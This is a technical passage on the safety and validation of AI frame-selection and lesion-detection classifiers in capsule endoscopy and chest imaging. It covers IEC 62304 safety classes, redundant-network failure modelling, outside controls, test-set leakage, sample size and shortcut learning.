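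IEC 60601-1 does not cover software sold on its own, such as AutoEF, but the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), does. Annex I, section 17.1 applies to devices that contain programmable electronics and to software that is itself a device. Manufacturers must have appropriate means in place to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible consequent risks or impairment of performance" in a single fault condition. This wording is in one respect weaker than the usual summary, that a single fault must not cause unacceptable risk, because reducing a risk as far as possible may still leave a large one. However, the clause also covers impaired performance, so it applies if a fault lowers a gate's sensitivity from 95% to 70%, even before anyone can identify a patient who was harmed.

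IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, contains the rule closest to "assume that it fails". It sorts software into three safety classes: class A if no injury is possible, class B if only non-serious injury is possible, and class C if death or serious injury is possible. Writers often misquote the rule about failure. According to the Johner Institute, the 2006 edition stated that the probability of a malfunction "shall be assumed to be 100%". Hardly any software would have been acceptable if manufacturers had treated this as an estimate of real risk. The 2015 revision dropped that sentence but kept a narrower rule that manufacturers assume a failure probability of 1 only when determining the safety class. They may use realistic figures in the risk analysis.

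The *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* from LDRA, which sells software testing tools, presents the revised classification procedure as a decision tree. The manufacturer first asks whether a software failure could create a hazardous situation. If it could, the manufacturer asks whether the risk would still be unacceptable after accounting for risk controls outside the software. If it would, the severity of the possible harm determines whether the software is class B or class C. Before the revision, only hardware controls could lower the class. The Johner Institute now also accepts a second software system on its own hardware, or a user who checks the result before anyone acts on it. A monitoring program inside the same software system may reduce the risk, but it does not lower the class.

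To classify software that selects 100 capsule frames, the manufacturer assumes that it fails and omits every frame showing a tumour. If the reader sees only the selected frames, a patient with cancer gets a normal result, and the software belongs in class C. If the reader always reviews the full recording as well, the manufacturer can argue for a lower class but has to show that this check works. The Johner Institute says that controls carried out by people usually need usability tests, so a sentence in the manual telling physicians to review the whole video would not be enough.

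A high safety class mainly obliges the manufacturer to document more of the design and testing, and does not make a classifier more accurate. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) states that the standard does not cover validation of the finished device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A classifier could therefore comply with every class C requirement and still miss a fifth of all tumours.

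The IEC is preparing a second edition of IEC 62304. The draft replaces the three safety classes with two levels, one roughly equivalent to class A and the other to classes B and C combined, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and that publication might slip to 2029. The change may matter little for gates, because it would keep the main boundary between software with an effective outside control and software without one.

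### From a software failure to a harmed patient

Assuming that software fails is very different from assuming that a patient comes to harm. Several other things have to go wrong first:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{lesion}) \times P(\text{gate loses it}) \times P(\text{nothing else finds it in time}) \times P(\text{delay causes serious harm})$$

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose 5% of patients have a dangerous lesion and a delayed diagnosis seriously harms a quarter of those whose lesion is lost. The table gives the resulting frequency of serious harm per examination for two gates and two levels of outside protection.

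| | Other paths recover 20% of lost lesions | Other paths recover 90% of lost lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Gate loses 5% of lesions | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Gate assumed to lose every lesion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 800 |

The upper row is for risk analysis, and the lower row is for deciding the safety class. Better outside protection reduces harm eightfold in both rows, so its relative benefit does not depend on how good the gate is. This makes it attractive to a manufacturer who is unsure of the gate's true miss rate. Nobody should use the lower row as a forecast, because it overstates the harm from a gate with a 5% miss rate by a factor of 20.

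### A classifier that misses 5% as specified

Suppose a gate is required to pass at least 95% of lesions and passes exactly 95%. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 defined the malfunction in question as software "not behaving in accordance with its specification", but this gate meets its specification while missing one lesion in 20. Its misses also do not fit the definition of a single fault condition, because no protective measure is defective and an event that happens to one lesion in 20 is hardly abnormal.

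Single-fault rules, as worded, do not cover these misses, but that makes the manufacturer's task harder. The Johner Institute recommends that designers treat a fault as part of the normal condition if it is likely, if nobody can detect it, or if nobody can estimate its probability. Expected misses are likely, and nobody can detect them when they occur. The device must therefore be acceptably safe with these misses already happening, and must remain so when a real fault also occurs.

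Expected misses can also far outnumber the lesions lost to faults. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 examinations are in patients with an important lesion, and that a gate working as specified loses 50 of these lesions. A software fault that removes every useful frame from one examination in 1,000 would affect 10 examinations, of which on average one involves a lesion. An analysis that considered only faults would address about one of the 51 lost lesions.

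European law covers such misses even when there is no fault. Section 15.1 of the same annex requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose, and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. A gate must therefore be judged on whether a 5% loss is acceptable for patients with suspected tumours. Meeting a specification does not show that it is, because the manufacturer wrote the specification.

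The term "fault" is still useful for departures from the specified performance. A corrupted weights file is a fault in the ordinary sense, and so is installing the wrong version. A new camera that cuts sensitivity from 95% to 70% is less clear-cut, because nothing in the code has changed, but it can fit the definition as a single abnormal condition. A manufacturer following IEC's interpretation sheet could set two limits. In normal condition, the gate must pass an informative frame for, say, 98% of lesions. In single fault condition, the workstation must detect that the gate's output is implausible and show the full recording.

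### Why a second network may add little

An obvious remedy is to add a second classifier and discard a frame only if both networks reject it. If each network misses 5% of lesions and their errors are independent, both miss the same lesion 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to correct for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that makes the other fail too, and that the rest are independent. If *p* is the miss rate of each network, then

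$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. With *p* = 5% and β = 30%, the total is 0.015 + 0.035², or about 1.6%. That is more than six times the figure for independent networks, and shared failures account for nearly all of it. The table also gives results for three networks, assuming that a shared cause affects all of them.

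| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two networks both miss | Three networks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 30% | 1.62% | 1.50% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 100% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

When β is substantial, a third network adds almost no protection, so designers gain far more by reducing the failures that two networks share than by adding another.

The amount of overlap depends partly on how the developers built the networks. Duplicating a component protects against random failures such as ageing parts, but not against design errors, because the duplicate contains the same errors. Two copies of one trained network, run in the same way on the same image, give the same answer, so β is 100%. The Johner Institute recommends diversity against design errors, for example through different tools, libraries and development teams. Classifiers should also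 be trained on different images labelled by different experts, since two teams that use the same recordings may well produce networks with the same gaps.

Diverse development does not remove causes of shared errors that lie in the images. In the previous section's example, 4% of lesions were hard to see. Suppose that two separately built networks each miss 80% of the hard lesions and about 1.9% of the others, which again averages 5%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both networks miss 0.04 × 0.8² + 0.96 × 0.019², or about 2.6%, of all lesions. This is equivalent to a β of about 50%, although the networks share no code or training data.

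Developers can measure how often the two networks miss the same lesions by testing both on one set. If each network misses 50 of 1,000 lesions, the expected number of joint misses is two or three if their errors are independent and about 16 if β is 30%. Each network's sensitivity is 95% in both cases, so the separate sensitivity figures can't distinguish them. If each network keeps 15% of the normal frames, a pair with independent errors keeps about 28% of them. The second network is therefore worth having only if the pair misses fewer lesions than a single network whose threshold has been lowered so that it also keeps 28%.

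The rule for combining the two outputs also matters. If the device discards a frame whenever either network rejects it, and the networks' misses are independent, the miss rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%. The Johner Institute warns that a second channel can make a system less safe, and this is one way that can happen.

Some designs deliberately give up independence to save computing power. Software that looks for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower gullet that raises the risk of cancer, often has one network that filters out uninformative frames and another that looks for cancer in the rest. Each has its own encoder, the layers that turn an image into a set of features. *Efficient endoscopic frame informativeness assessment by reusing the encoder* (Mammadli, van der Sommen and colleagues, 2022) describes a merged network that uses the same features for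 both tasks. Merging reduced the number of weights from 16 million to 11 million and calculations from 502 million to 452 million. The merged network ran up to twice as fast and classified about as well.

Whether the merger makes the device less safe depends on the filter's job. If the filter only saves time, shared errors may even help, because a chain loses fewer lesions when its two stages miss the same ones. The merger is dangerous if the designers also rely on the filter to keep out images on which the detector is unreliable. For example, a new light source may distort the shared features, causing the filter to pass a poor frame as informative and the detector to find nothing in it. Good average accuracy on both tasks does not rule this out, because it doesn't measure how often the filter and detector fail together.

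Older filters had less in common with the detectors they served. *Classification of Informative Frames in Colonoscopy Videos Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes earlier methods that relied on edges or wavelets (a way of splitting an image into coarse and fine detail) and proposes a neural network for the task. A simple edge detector is probably a worse filter than a modern network, but it has an advantage as a check on one because its mistakes are likely to have different causes.

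### Controls outside the gate

An effective control must use data that the gating classifier has not already removed. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the original recording. The capsule that Bause and colleagues propose would discard images inside the patient's body, which rules out any control that depends on reviewing them later.

If the recording is intact, a clinic can review it in full whenever the gate's result is negative, as Giordano and colleagues recommend for TOP100. The added reading time depends on how many results are negative. In Barcelona, the TOP100 reader cleared 35 of 111 patients. If the median reading times of 1.9 and 23 minutes are treated as averages, reviewing those 35 in full would bring the mean to about 9 minutes per patient, still well below 23. In Sheffield, 72.5% of TOP100 readings produced no diagnosis, and with the same reading times the mean would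 be nearly 19 minutes. A clinic where most patients are negative would therefore lose most of the time saved. The rule also doesn't protect a patient when the selector shows an ulcer but omits a tumour, because a positive result doesn't trigger a full review.

An alarm on the rejection rate is easy to add. The software of Oh and colleagues removed 40.6% of images overall, so an alarm set at 80% would have flagged the patient with bleeding whose recording lost 99% of its images, and the reader could have opened the full recording. But the alarm would not catch the loss of a small lesion, because rejecting 20 frames of a tumour from a recording of 50,000 changes the rate by only 0.04 percentage points. It is also useless for TOP100, which always keeps 100 frames. A plausibility check on organ boundaries may be more sensitive. An unusually late entry into the small bowel, like the delays of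 30 to 67 minutes that Nam and colleagues recorded, could prompt the reader to check the boundary by eye.

Hospitals can also monitor the selector by tracking the rate of diagnosis across patients. If full reading produces a diagnosis in 36% of examinations and the rate falls to 27.5% after the hospital starts using the selector, the drop exceeds two standard errors after about 130 examinations. This works only if the hospital knows its earlier rate and its mix of patients has not changed.

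Audits of discarded frames estimate the miss rate more directly, but recover few of the affected patients. If the gate discards 49,900 frames from a recording and 20 of them show a lesion, an auditor who checks 500 of the discarded frames at random has only an 18% chance of seeing the lesion. Rereading whole recordings is more informative. In the example with 10,000 examinations and 50 lost lesions, a full reread of a random 5% of examinations would uncover two or three of the lesions on average. If the gate's miss rate rose to 20%, the same audit would uncover about 10, enough to raise suspicion. An audit can therefore detect a deteriorating gate, as clause 4.7 requires for a first fault, provided it does so before the other safeguard fails. Auditors could save time by concentrating on frames that the gate narrowly rejected, but they would then overlook lesions that it rejected with confidence.

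As a self-test, the software can run the gate on a few stored images each time it starts and compare the results with the known answers. This detects a corrupted file or a wrong version, but not errors caused by a new camera or an unfamiliar disease. If the self-test fails or the gate crashes, the workstation should show every image.

Because a self-test runs inside the same software as the gate, it cannot lower the safety class under IEC 62304. The Johner Institute goes further and says that external measures do not work for standalone software. That seems too strong, because the institute accepts a check by the user in its more recent article on safety classes. But standalone software has no mechanical stop or hardware cut-off, so in practice its external controls are people, clinical procedures and separate systems.

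A second test of a different kind offers the most independence. A patient with unexplained anaemia and a negative capsule result can have another blood count after a few weeks, then a scan or conventional endoscopy if the anaemia persists. Bubbles, poor lighting and gaps in the training images do not affect a blood count, so it shares few causes of error with the classifier. However, it can miss a tumour that is not bleeding. The clinic has to schedule the repeat test when it issues the negative result, because a reassured patient may not come back.

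## Test sets, reference standards and sample size

The strength of the outside controls a gate needs depends on how often the gate misses, which manufacturers usually estimate in a standalone test. They run the algorithm without a clinician on images that were not used to develop it, and compare its output with a reference standard. ProScan's lesion detector was tested this way on 218 patients. According to the FDA summary, its specificity was 97.5% per image and 37% per patient. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how likely the detector is to miss a particular lesion.

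### Dividing the patients

The company collected recordings of 2,642 patients from eight institutions in China. It trained the lesion detector on 1,476 of them and tested it on 218 others, with no patient in both groups. This separation matters because images of one patient resemble each other, so a network trained on some of them may do well on the rest by recognizing that patient's anatomy or the look of that recording. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the test images has reached the model during training.

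Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how accuracy changes when images from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. They trained four common networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour, using 3,064 magnetic resonance images from 233 patients. When they kept each patient's images in a single set, accuracy averaged over the tumour types was between 92.5% and 94.6%. When they divided the images without regard to patient, it rose to between 96.7% and 98.2%. This gain of three to five percentage points means that the second split understated the networks' error rate by 56% to 70%.

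The cause of the gain is less certain than its size. In a further experiment, Li and Oluwadare kept the test images fixed and added training images from either the patients in the test set or other patients with the same type of tumour. Only one of the five planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They also could not separate the effect of a patient's anatomy from that of the scanner settings shared by the patient's images. Other studies have found larger effects. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites work on brain scans in which the way the data were split changed accuracy by tens of percentage points.

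Leakage is almost unavoidable if developers split a collection by image. Suppose a patient has 13 images and 80% of all images go into training at random. If one of the patient's images is in the test set, the chance that none of the other 12 is in the training set is 0.2¹², or about 4 in a billion. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports an audit of a public brain-tumour benchmark with 1,600 test images. The auditors could trace only 201 to a known patient, but 192 of those had another image of the same patient in the training set.

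ProScan's developers avoided leakage within each network, but not necessarily between the two. For the tract-site network, which decides where the lesion detector runs, they drew 1,386 training patients and 424 test patients from the same 2,642 patients. The two networks' patient groups add up to 3,504, so at least 862 people must have been in both. The FDA summary states that patients used to train one function may have been in the test set for the other. This does not affect the lesion test, because every image in it was known to show small bowel. It would affect a test of the complete chain on the same 218 patients, because the tract-site network might have trained on some of them.

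### Who decides what is abnormal

Three gastroenterologists labelled the images for ProScan's lesion test in two rounds. They first divided the videos among themselves at random and marked the stretches of small bowel with and without lesions. The company then sampled images from both, and all three doctors labelled every image separately. If they did not all agree, two arbitration experts reviewed the image independently and could change the label. The experts discussed difficult images together.

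If each doctor mislabels 10% of images and their errors are independent, all three give the same wrong label to only one image in 1,000, and about 27% of images go to arbitration because the labels differ. But readers tend to struggle with the same images, and capsule readers often disagree. *Unmet Needs of Artificial Intelligence in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* cites a meta-analysis of reader agreement that found "perfect" or "good" agreement only 23% of the time. Arbitration helps with these disagreements, but not when all three doctors overlook a flat lesion behind bubbles, because their labels match and the image is never sent to the arbiters.

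Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If 3% of the 3,618 images labelled abnormal in ProScan's test were really normal, a perfect detector would classify those 109 images as normal, and its measured sensitivity would be 97%. Conversely, if both the doctors and the network miss a lesion, the image is counted as correctly classified. Such shared misses are more likely if the network was trained on the same doctors' labels. The three gastroenterologists who labelled ProScan's test images probably labelled its training images too, because the FDA summary describes one labelling procedure for the whole dataset.

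A different kind of examination can provide a more independent reference standard. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Every patient had also had computed tomography (CT), which shows the chest in cross-section. Radiologists used the CT scan to establish whether an abnormality was present, then judged whether it was also visible on the X-ray. For the main analysis, they counted an X-ray as abnormal only if the abnormality was visible on it.

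This rule is fair because the software cannot find what the X-ray does not show, but it reintroduces human judgement. Basar and colleagues treated lung nodules smaller than 6 mm as invisible on X-ray, so they would have counted a correctly marked 5 mm nodule as a false positive. Their sensitivity of 77% for nodules and masses is therefore not the share of all patients with nodules whose X-rays the software would flag.

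The capsule studies described so far have a similar limit. Their reference standard comes from people reading capsule images, so they include only lesions that the camera photographed and a reader noticed.

### Fixing the threshold beforehand

Developers should choose the threshold on separate data and record it before running the test. If they choose it on the test images, it will partly fit chance features of those images, and the results will be better than on new patients. The risk is greatest when few images are abnormal. *CARE-X* (2026) reports a test of a chest X-ray model on 1,047 images for five rare conditions, each present in 2.6% to 5.2% of the images, or about 27 to 54. The developers chose each threshold on the same images they used to report results. They disclosed this and used cross-validation to estimate how much it inflated the results, repeatedly choosing the threshold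 on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

ProScan's tract-site test appears to have a similar weakness, because the wording of the FDA summary suggests that the company used the test predictions to set the device's final thresholds. The summary does not state the lesion detector's threshold or how the company chose it.

Miyazono and colleagues did better with SEE-AI, because they took its threshold of 0.1 from an earlier study. Basar and colleagues could not adjust the threshold, because they received only hChestXR's positive or negative results at the manufacturer's locked setting of 0.50, as a hospital would.

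Using a test set repeatedly causes the same problem more slowly. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a detector on 129 abnormal patients, each version truly detects 95% of such patients, and the versions' misses are unrelated. On average, the best-scoring version will miss only two or three patients and appear to detect 98%. Versions of one network usually share many misses, so the overestimate would be smaller in practice, but it always favours the developer. In *AI–Enabled Medical Devices and Diagnostics*, Pennello and Samuelson of the FDA list testing an updated model on the original model's test data among the field's unresolved problems.

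### Counting images, lesions or patients

ProScan's lesion test gave these results.

| Unit | Abnormal and flagged | Sensitivity | Normal and passed | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 3,439 of 3,618 | 95.05% | 14,743 of 15,115 | 97.5% |
| Patient | 127 of 129 | 98% | 33 of 89 | 37% |
| Lesion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Specificity falls so sharply at patient level because the company counted a patient as positive if the software flagged even one image. If the software leaves each normal image unflagged with probability *s*, and its errors are independent, a normal patient with *n* images has no false alarms with probability *sⁿ*. With a per-image specificity of 97.5% and forty images, that probability is about 36%.

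The test set contained about 69 normal images per patient, for which the formula gives a patient-level specificity of about 18%. If the patient-level analysis used those same images, false alarms must have been concentrated in some patients, perhaps those with many bubbles. In the SEE-AI study, the median full small-bowel video had about 10,000 images. If all of them were normal, a detector with 97.5% specificity would raise about 250 false alarms, and hardly any patient would be classified as normal. Patient-level specificity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many images were analysed per patient.

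The one-image rule also inflates sensitivity, because a false alarm can turn a miss into a success. If the detector overlooks a patient's tumour but flags a bubble elsewhere, the patient still counts as detected. In ProScan's test, 63% of the normal patients had at least one false alarm. If false alarms were equally common in abnormal patients, a detector that found no lesions at all would have a patient-level sensitivity of 63%. Two abnormal patients had no flags, which suggests that the detector missed every lesion image in about five patients (2 / 0.37), three of whom counted as detected only because of false alarms. Counting those three as misses would give a sensitivity of about 96%. Basar and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a detection only if the software's box was in the right place.

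Neither row of ProScan's results shows how many lesions the detector found. It missed 179 abnormal images, and patients with abnormalities had an average of 28 abnormal images each. The misses could be one or two images from each patient, with every lesion flagged in other frames, or they could be every image of six lesions. A patient with a small erosion and a tumour counts as detected even if the software flags only the erosion. The FDA noted this uncertainty and required lesion-level results from the post-market study.

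Even a result described as "per patient" may use another unit. Miyazono and colleagues examined 249 recordings but calculated per-patient sensitivity from a total of 468, because they counted a patient once for each type of lesion. In the same study, readers without AI found 89.5% of the 825 erosions but recognised only 76.5% of the 98 patients who had any. A few patients with many erosions probably supplied most of the total, and such patients are hard to overlook. The per-patient figure is therefore a better guide to how often readers would recognise a patient with only one erosion.

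### What 129 abnormal patients can prove

The detector flagged something in all but two of the 129 abnormal patients, an observed miss rate of 1.6%. The FDA summary gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 93.95% to 99.71%, so the result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. Even if a clinic's patients closely resemble those in the test, the device could miss from about 3 to 60 of every 1,000 abnormal patients.

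A test with no misses does not show that the miss rate is zero. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, statisticians ask which miss rate *p* would give only a 5% chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be 2.3% with no misses in 129 patients. A manufacturer needs about 300 abnormal cases without a miss to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%. With one miss, the 1% claim requires about 475 cases, and with two it requires about 630.

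The manufacturer needs these numbers for each kind of lesion it makes a claim about. In Sheffield, about 6% of examinations showed a tumour or polyp, so collecting 300 such examinations from ordinary practice would take nearly 5,000 examinations in total. ProScan's subgroup analyses showed no major differences in patient-level results by lesion type, but with only two missed patients in total, they had almost no chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity. Only 21 of the 940 patients in Basar and colleagues' study had a collapsed lung. The software detected 90% of these cases, with an interval from 71% to 97%.

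Counting images seems to solve the problem, since ProScan's test had 3,618 abnormal ones. The published interval for image-level sensitivity is only 94.3% to 95.7%. That is what the standard calculation gives if every image is an independent piece of evidence, but 28 images of one patient are worth much less than one image each from 28 patients. The usual correction divides the number of images by a factor that depends on the average number per patient, *m*, and on the correlation ρ between results for images of the same patient:

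$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With *m* = 28 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 9.1, so the 3,618 images carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. The FDA summary does not report a correlation, so the table shows the effect of several possible values.

| Correlation within a patient (ρ) | Effective number of images | Approximate 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
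| 0 | 3,618 | 94.3% to 95.8% |
| 0.1 | 978 | 93.7% to 96.4% |
| 0.3 | 398 | 92.9% to 97.2% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 92.4% to 97.7% |
| 1 | 129 | 91.3% to 98.8% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the interval is about three times as wide as the published one. It would be wider still if a few patients supplied most of the images.

Researchers who have the original data can avoid guessing the correlation by using a patient-level bootstrap, as Li and Oluwadare did. They drew patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, kept all the images of each patient drawn, and recalculated the result. They repeated this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For one network, the gain from leakage was 4.3 percentage points, with an interval from 2.4 to 6.7. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) also found that the way researchers combine results strongly affects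 how reliable an interval is. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand.

### Which patients are in the test

Developers often include more disease in a test set than a clinic would see, because waiting for rare cases is slow. In ProScan's test, 59% of patients and 19% of images were abnormal. The positive predictive value for images was 90%, but it would be 16% in a recording where 0.5% of the images were abnormal.

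Enrichment of this kind leaves sensitivity unchanged only if the added cases are as difficult as those in the clinic. In Devanand and colleagues' results for TOP100, sensitivity for tumours and polyps was 20.2% overall but 50.0% among patients whose doctors already suspected a mass or polyposis. Patients with polyposis have many polyps, any one of which can appear in the 100 selected frames. The published percentages imply that the TOP100 reader found 13 of 26 cases in the suspected group and only 4 of 58 among everyone else. A manufacturer that tested only the suspected group could truthfully report a sensitivity of 50%, while a clinic that uses the tool mainly to investigate anaemia might get a figure closer to 7%.

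The reader also found atrophy more often in affected examinations of patients with coeliac disease (32 of 54) than in the others (about 13 of 70).

A classifier's measured performance also depends on the kind of abnormality in the test set. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten chest X-ray classifiers on 466,135 images from six countries. At thresholds that gave 95% sensitivity, average specificity was 34% for diffuse findings, which spread over a large area, and 15% for focal ones such as nodules. The same software would therefore score much better on a test set made up mainly of fluid-filled lungs than on one made up of small nodules. Averaged over all findings, the best models cleared only 37% of the truly negative examinations. Most of the classifiers did worse on hospitals' own images than on public collections.

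*Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets* advises developers to match the test set to the intended setting, including the range of disease severity. Basar and colleagues could test only patients whose doctors had ordered a CT scan. These patients were probably sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray, and 47% of those tested had at least one of the abnormalities being studied.

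### Test sets built from difficult cases

A representative test set contains few unusual cases, so it may not reveal how a classifier handles them. Pennello and Samuelson point out that complex algorithms are likely to have complex failure modes, which are hard to identify in the small studies that manufacturers commonly use for validation. One remedy is to collect difficult cases deliberately and report the results on them separately.

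In *The Challenge Dataset* (2022), Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues described how a hospital could test a product before buying it. They assembled 410 chest X-rays at a community hospital system in Ontario. Of these, 250 were the most recent and 160 were edge cases, such as poor images, urgent or rare findings, and X-rays with a single abnormality. They set the minimum size of each group by the worst performance they would accept. If the developer claims 95% sensitivity, checking that sensitivity exceeds 70% takes 19 abnormal images, while checking that it exceeds 90% takes 203.

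The developer of the commercial product reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. Sanayei and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 75.2% and a specificity of 82.9% on the 250 recent images. Sensitivity was 50% to 52.5% for urgent, rare and single findings. The product and three comparison models trained on public data all missed an obvious case of air trapped around the heart, which can require emergency surgery.

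Some of the groups were very small. A sensitivity of 50% on 20 rare findings is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the set is better for detecting a serious weakness than for measuring it. Apart from 20 normal images of poor quality, the set had no normal edge cases, so it could not show which unusual but healthy patients would cause false alarms. The project was still feasible for an ordinary hospital, since the whole set amounted to about 1% of the images the hospital system takes in a year.

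Till, Scherkl and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of test set composition on AI performance*, applied the idea on a larger scale to wrist fractures in children. A radiologist graded the fractures as easy or difficult to see. The researchers built two test sets of 4,588 images each, one chosen at random and one in which half of the fractures were difficult. Eight versions of a classifier averaged 89% accuracy on the random set but only 78% on the second set. They recognised about 63% of the difficult fractures. Difficult fractures made up only 6% of the images in the random set, so missing them barely lowered the overall accuracy.

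The comparison relies on only one radiologist's opinion of which fractures were difficult. Till and colleagues also describe drawing images at random, not patients. If views of the same wrist were in both the training and test data, even the 63% may be too high.

A newer approach is to generate the difficult images by computer. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes altering chest X-rays to look like they came from another scanner or from a patient of the other sex. The resulting changes in performance closely matched those on real images from another scanner, but were less consistent for female patients. Such tests can therefore identify a likely problem, but real images are needed to confirm it.

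### Testing the gate itself

The lesion test bypassed ProScan's gate. A test of the gate must use complete recordings, including everything the gate would discard. The developers also need to know where every lesion is and which frames show it clearly enough to recognise.

One reader is not enough for this. Mushtaq and colleagues note that in some studies readers missed up to 19% of polyp-like lesions. If two readers each miss 19% independently, together they miss about 4%, and a third reader would reduce this further. The readers should finish before anyone runs the gate, so that its output cannot influence where they look. The recordings should also come from clinics that were not using the gate at the time. Otherwise, lesions hidden by the gate would be missing from the patients' records, and the developers would not select those patients.

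The main result should be the share of lesions of each type for which the gate keeps at least one informative frame. The table shows why, using hypothetical results for 1,000 lesions in 1,000 patients.

| Lesion type | Lesions in the recordings | Lesions with no telling frame kept | Share lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosions | 700 | 14 | 2% (1% to 3%) |
| Angiodysplasias | 250 | 5 | 2% (1% to 5%) |
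| Tumours | 50 | 10 | 20% (10% to 34%) |
| All | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% (2% to 4%) |

This gate keeps 97% of all lesions but loses one tumour in five. Developers should also report the share of abnormal frames discarded for each lesion type, because a gate that keeps one in fifty of a tumour's frames is closer to losing the tumour than one that keeps half. The overall figure for the frame selector that Oh and colleagues tested did not show the wide gap between its results for blood-vessel lesions and for polyps.

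The developers can then pass the frames that the gate kept to the lesion detector and count the lesions it finds. This measures the sensitivity of the whole chain without assuming that the two networks fail independently. The patients must be new to both networks, and the 218 patients in ProScan's lesion test may not be.

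## Irrelevant image features and hidden subgroups

If an irrelevant feature accompanies the disease in both the training and test images, a classifier that detects the feature can score as well on new patients as one that detects the disease. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Known examples include tubes, ink marks, printed letters and the overall look of one hospital's images.

The best-studied shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. The tube lets out air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It is visible on every X-ray taken while it is in place, so hospital archives hold many images that show both the disease and its treatment.

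### How training produces a shortcut

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far a network's scores are from the labels. The usual loss for each image is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the network's score for the correct label.

Suppose half of the training images show a collapsed lung, and 80% of these also show a drain, compared with 2% of the others. A network that detects drains perfectly but ignores the lungs would minimize its average loss by scoring images with a drain at 0.98 and all others at 0.17. It would classify 89% of the images correctly, with an average loss of 0.32, compared with 0.69 for a network that scores every image at 0.5.

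This early success also slows further learning. With this loss, each image corrects the network's raw output in proportion to the gap between the image's score and its label. The gap starts at 0.5, but for a treated patient it shrinks to about 0.02 once the network has learned to detect drains. Treated patients supply 80% of the examples of the disease, and the network now learns almost nothing from them about what a collapsed lung looks like.

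Networks tend to learn to recognise the drain first because it is easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) calls this preference simplicity bias. It cites a similar case in which models used heart monitor cables to identify atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung with a different cause.

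### Treated and untreated patients

Most studies of shortcuts measure performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{diseased}} > s_{\text{healthy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{diseased}} = s_{\text{healthy}})$$

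If three diseased images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the diseased image scores higher in five of the six pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The hypothetical drain detector has an overall AUROC of 0.89, which looks good. But its AUROC is 0.99 when it separates images of treated patients from all the healthy images, and only 0.49, slightly worse than chance, when it does the same for untreated patients.

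Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a milder version of this pattern in a real network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. After a radiologist had labelled the test images for drains, the AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore ranked a treated patient below a healthy one in 6% of pairs, and an untreated patient below a healthy one in 23%. Since 0.77 is well above chance, the network had also learned something about the disease itself.

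The overall AUROC was 0.87, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain. These figures are slightly inconsistent. If both groups were compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of 0.94 (with a drain) and 0.77 (without), or about 0.91. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would require drains in only about 59% of cases. The difference in AUROC between treated and untreated patients does not depend on this percentage.

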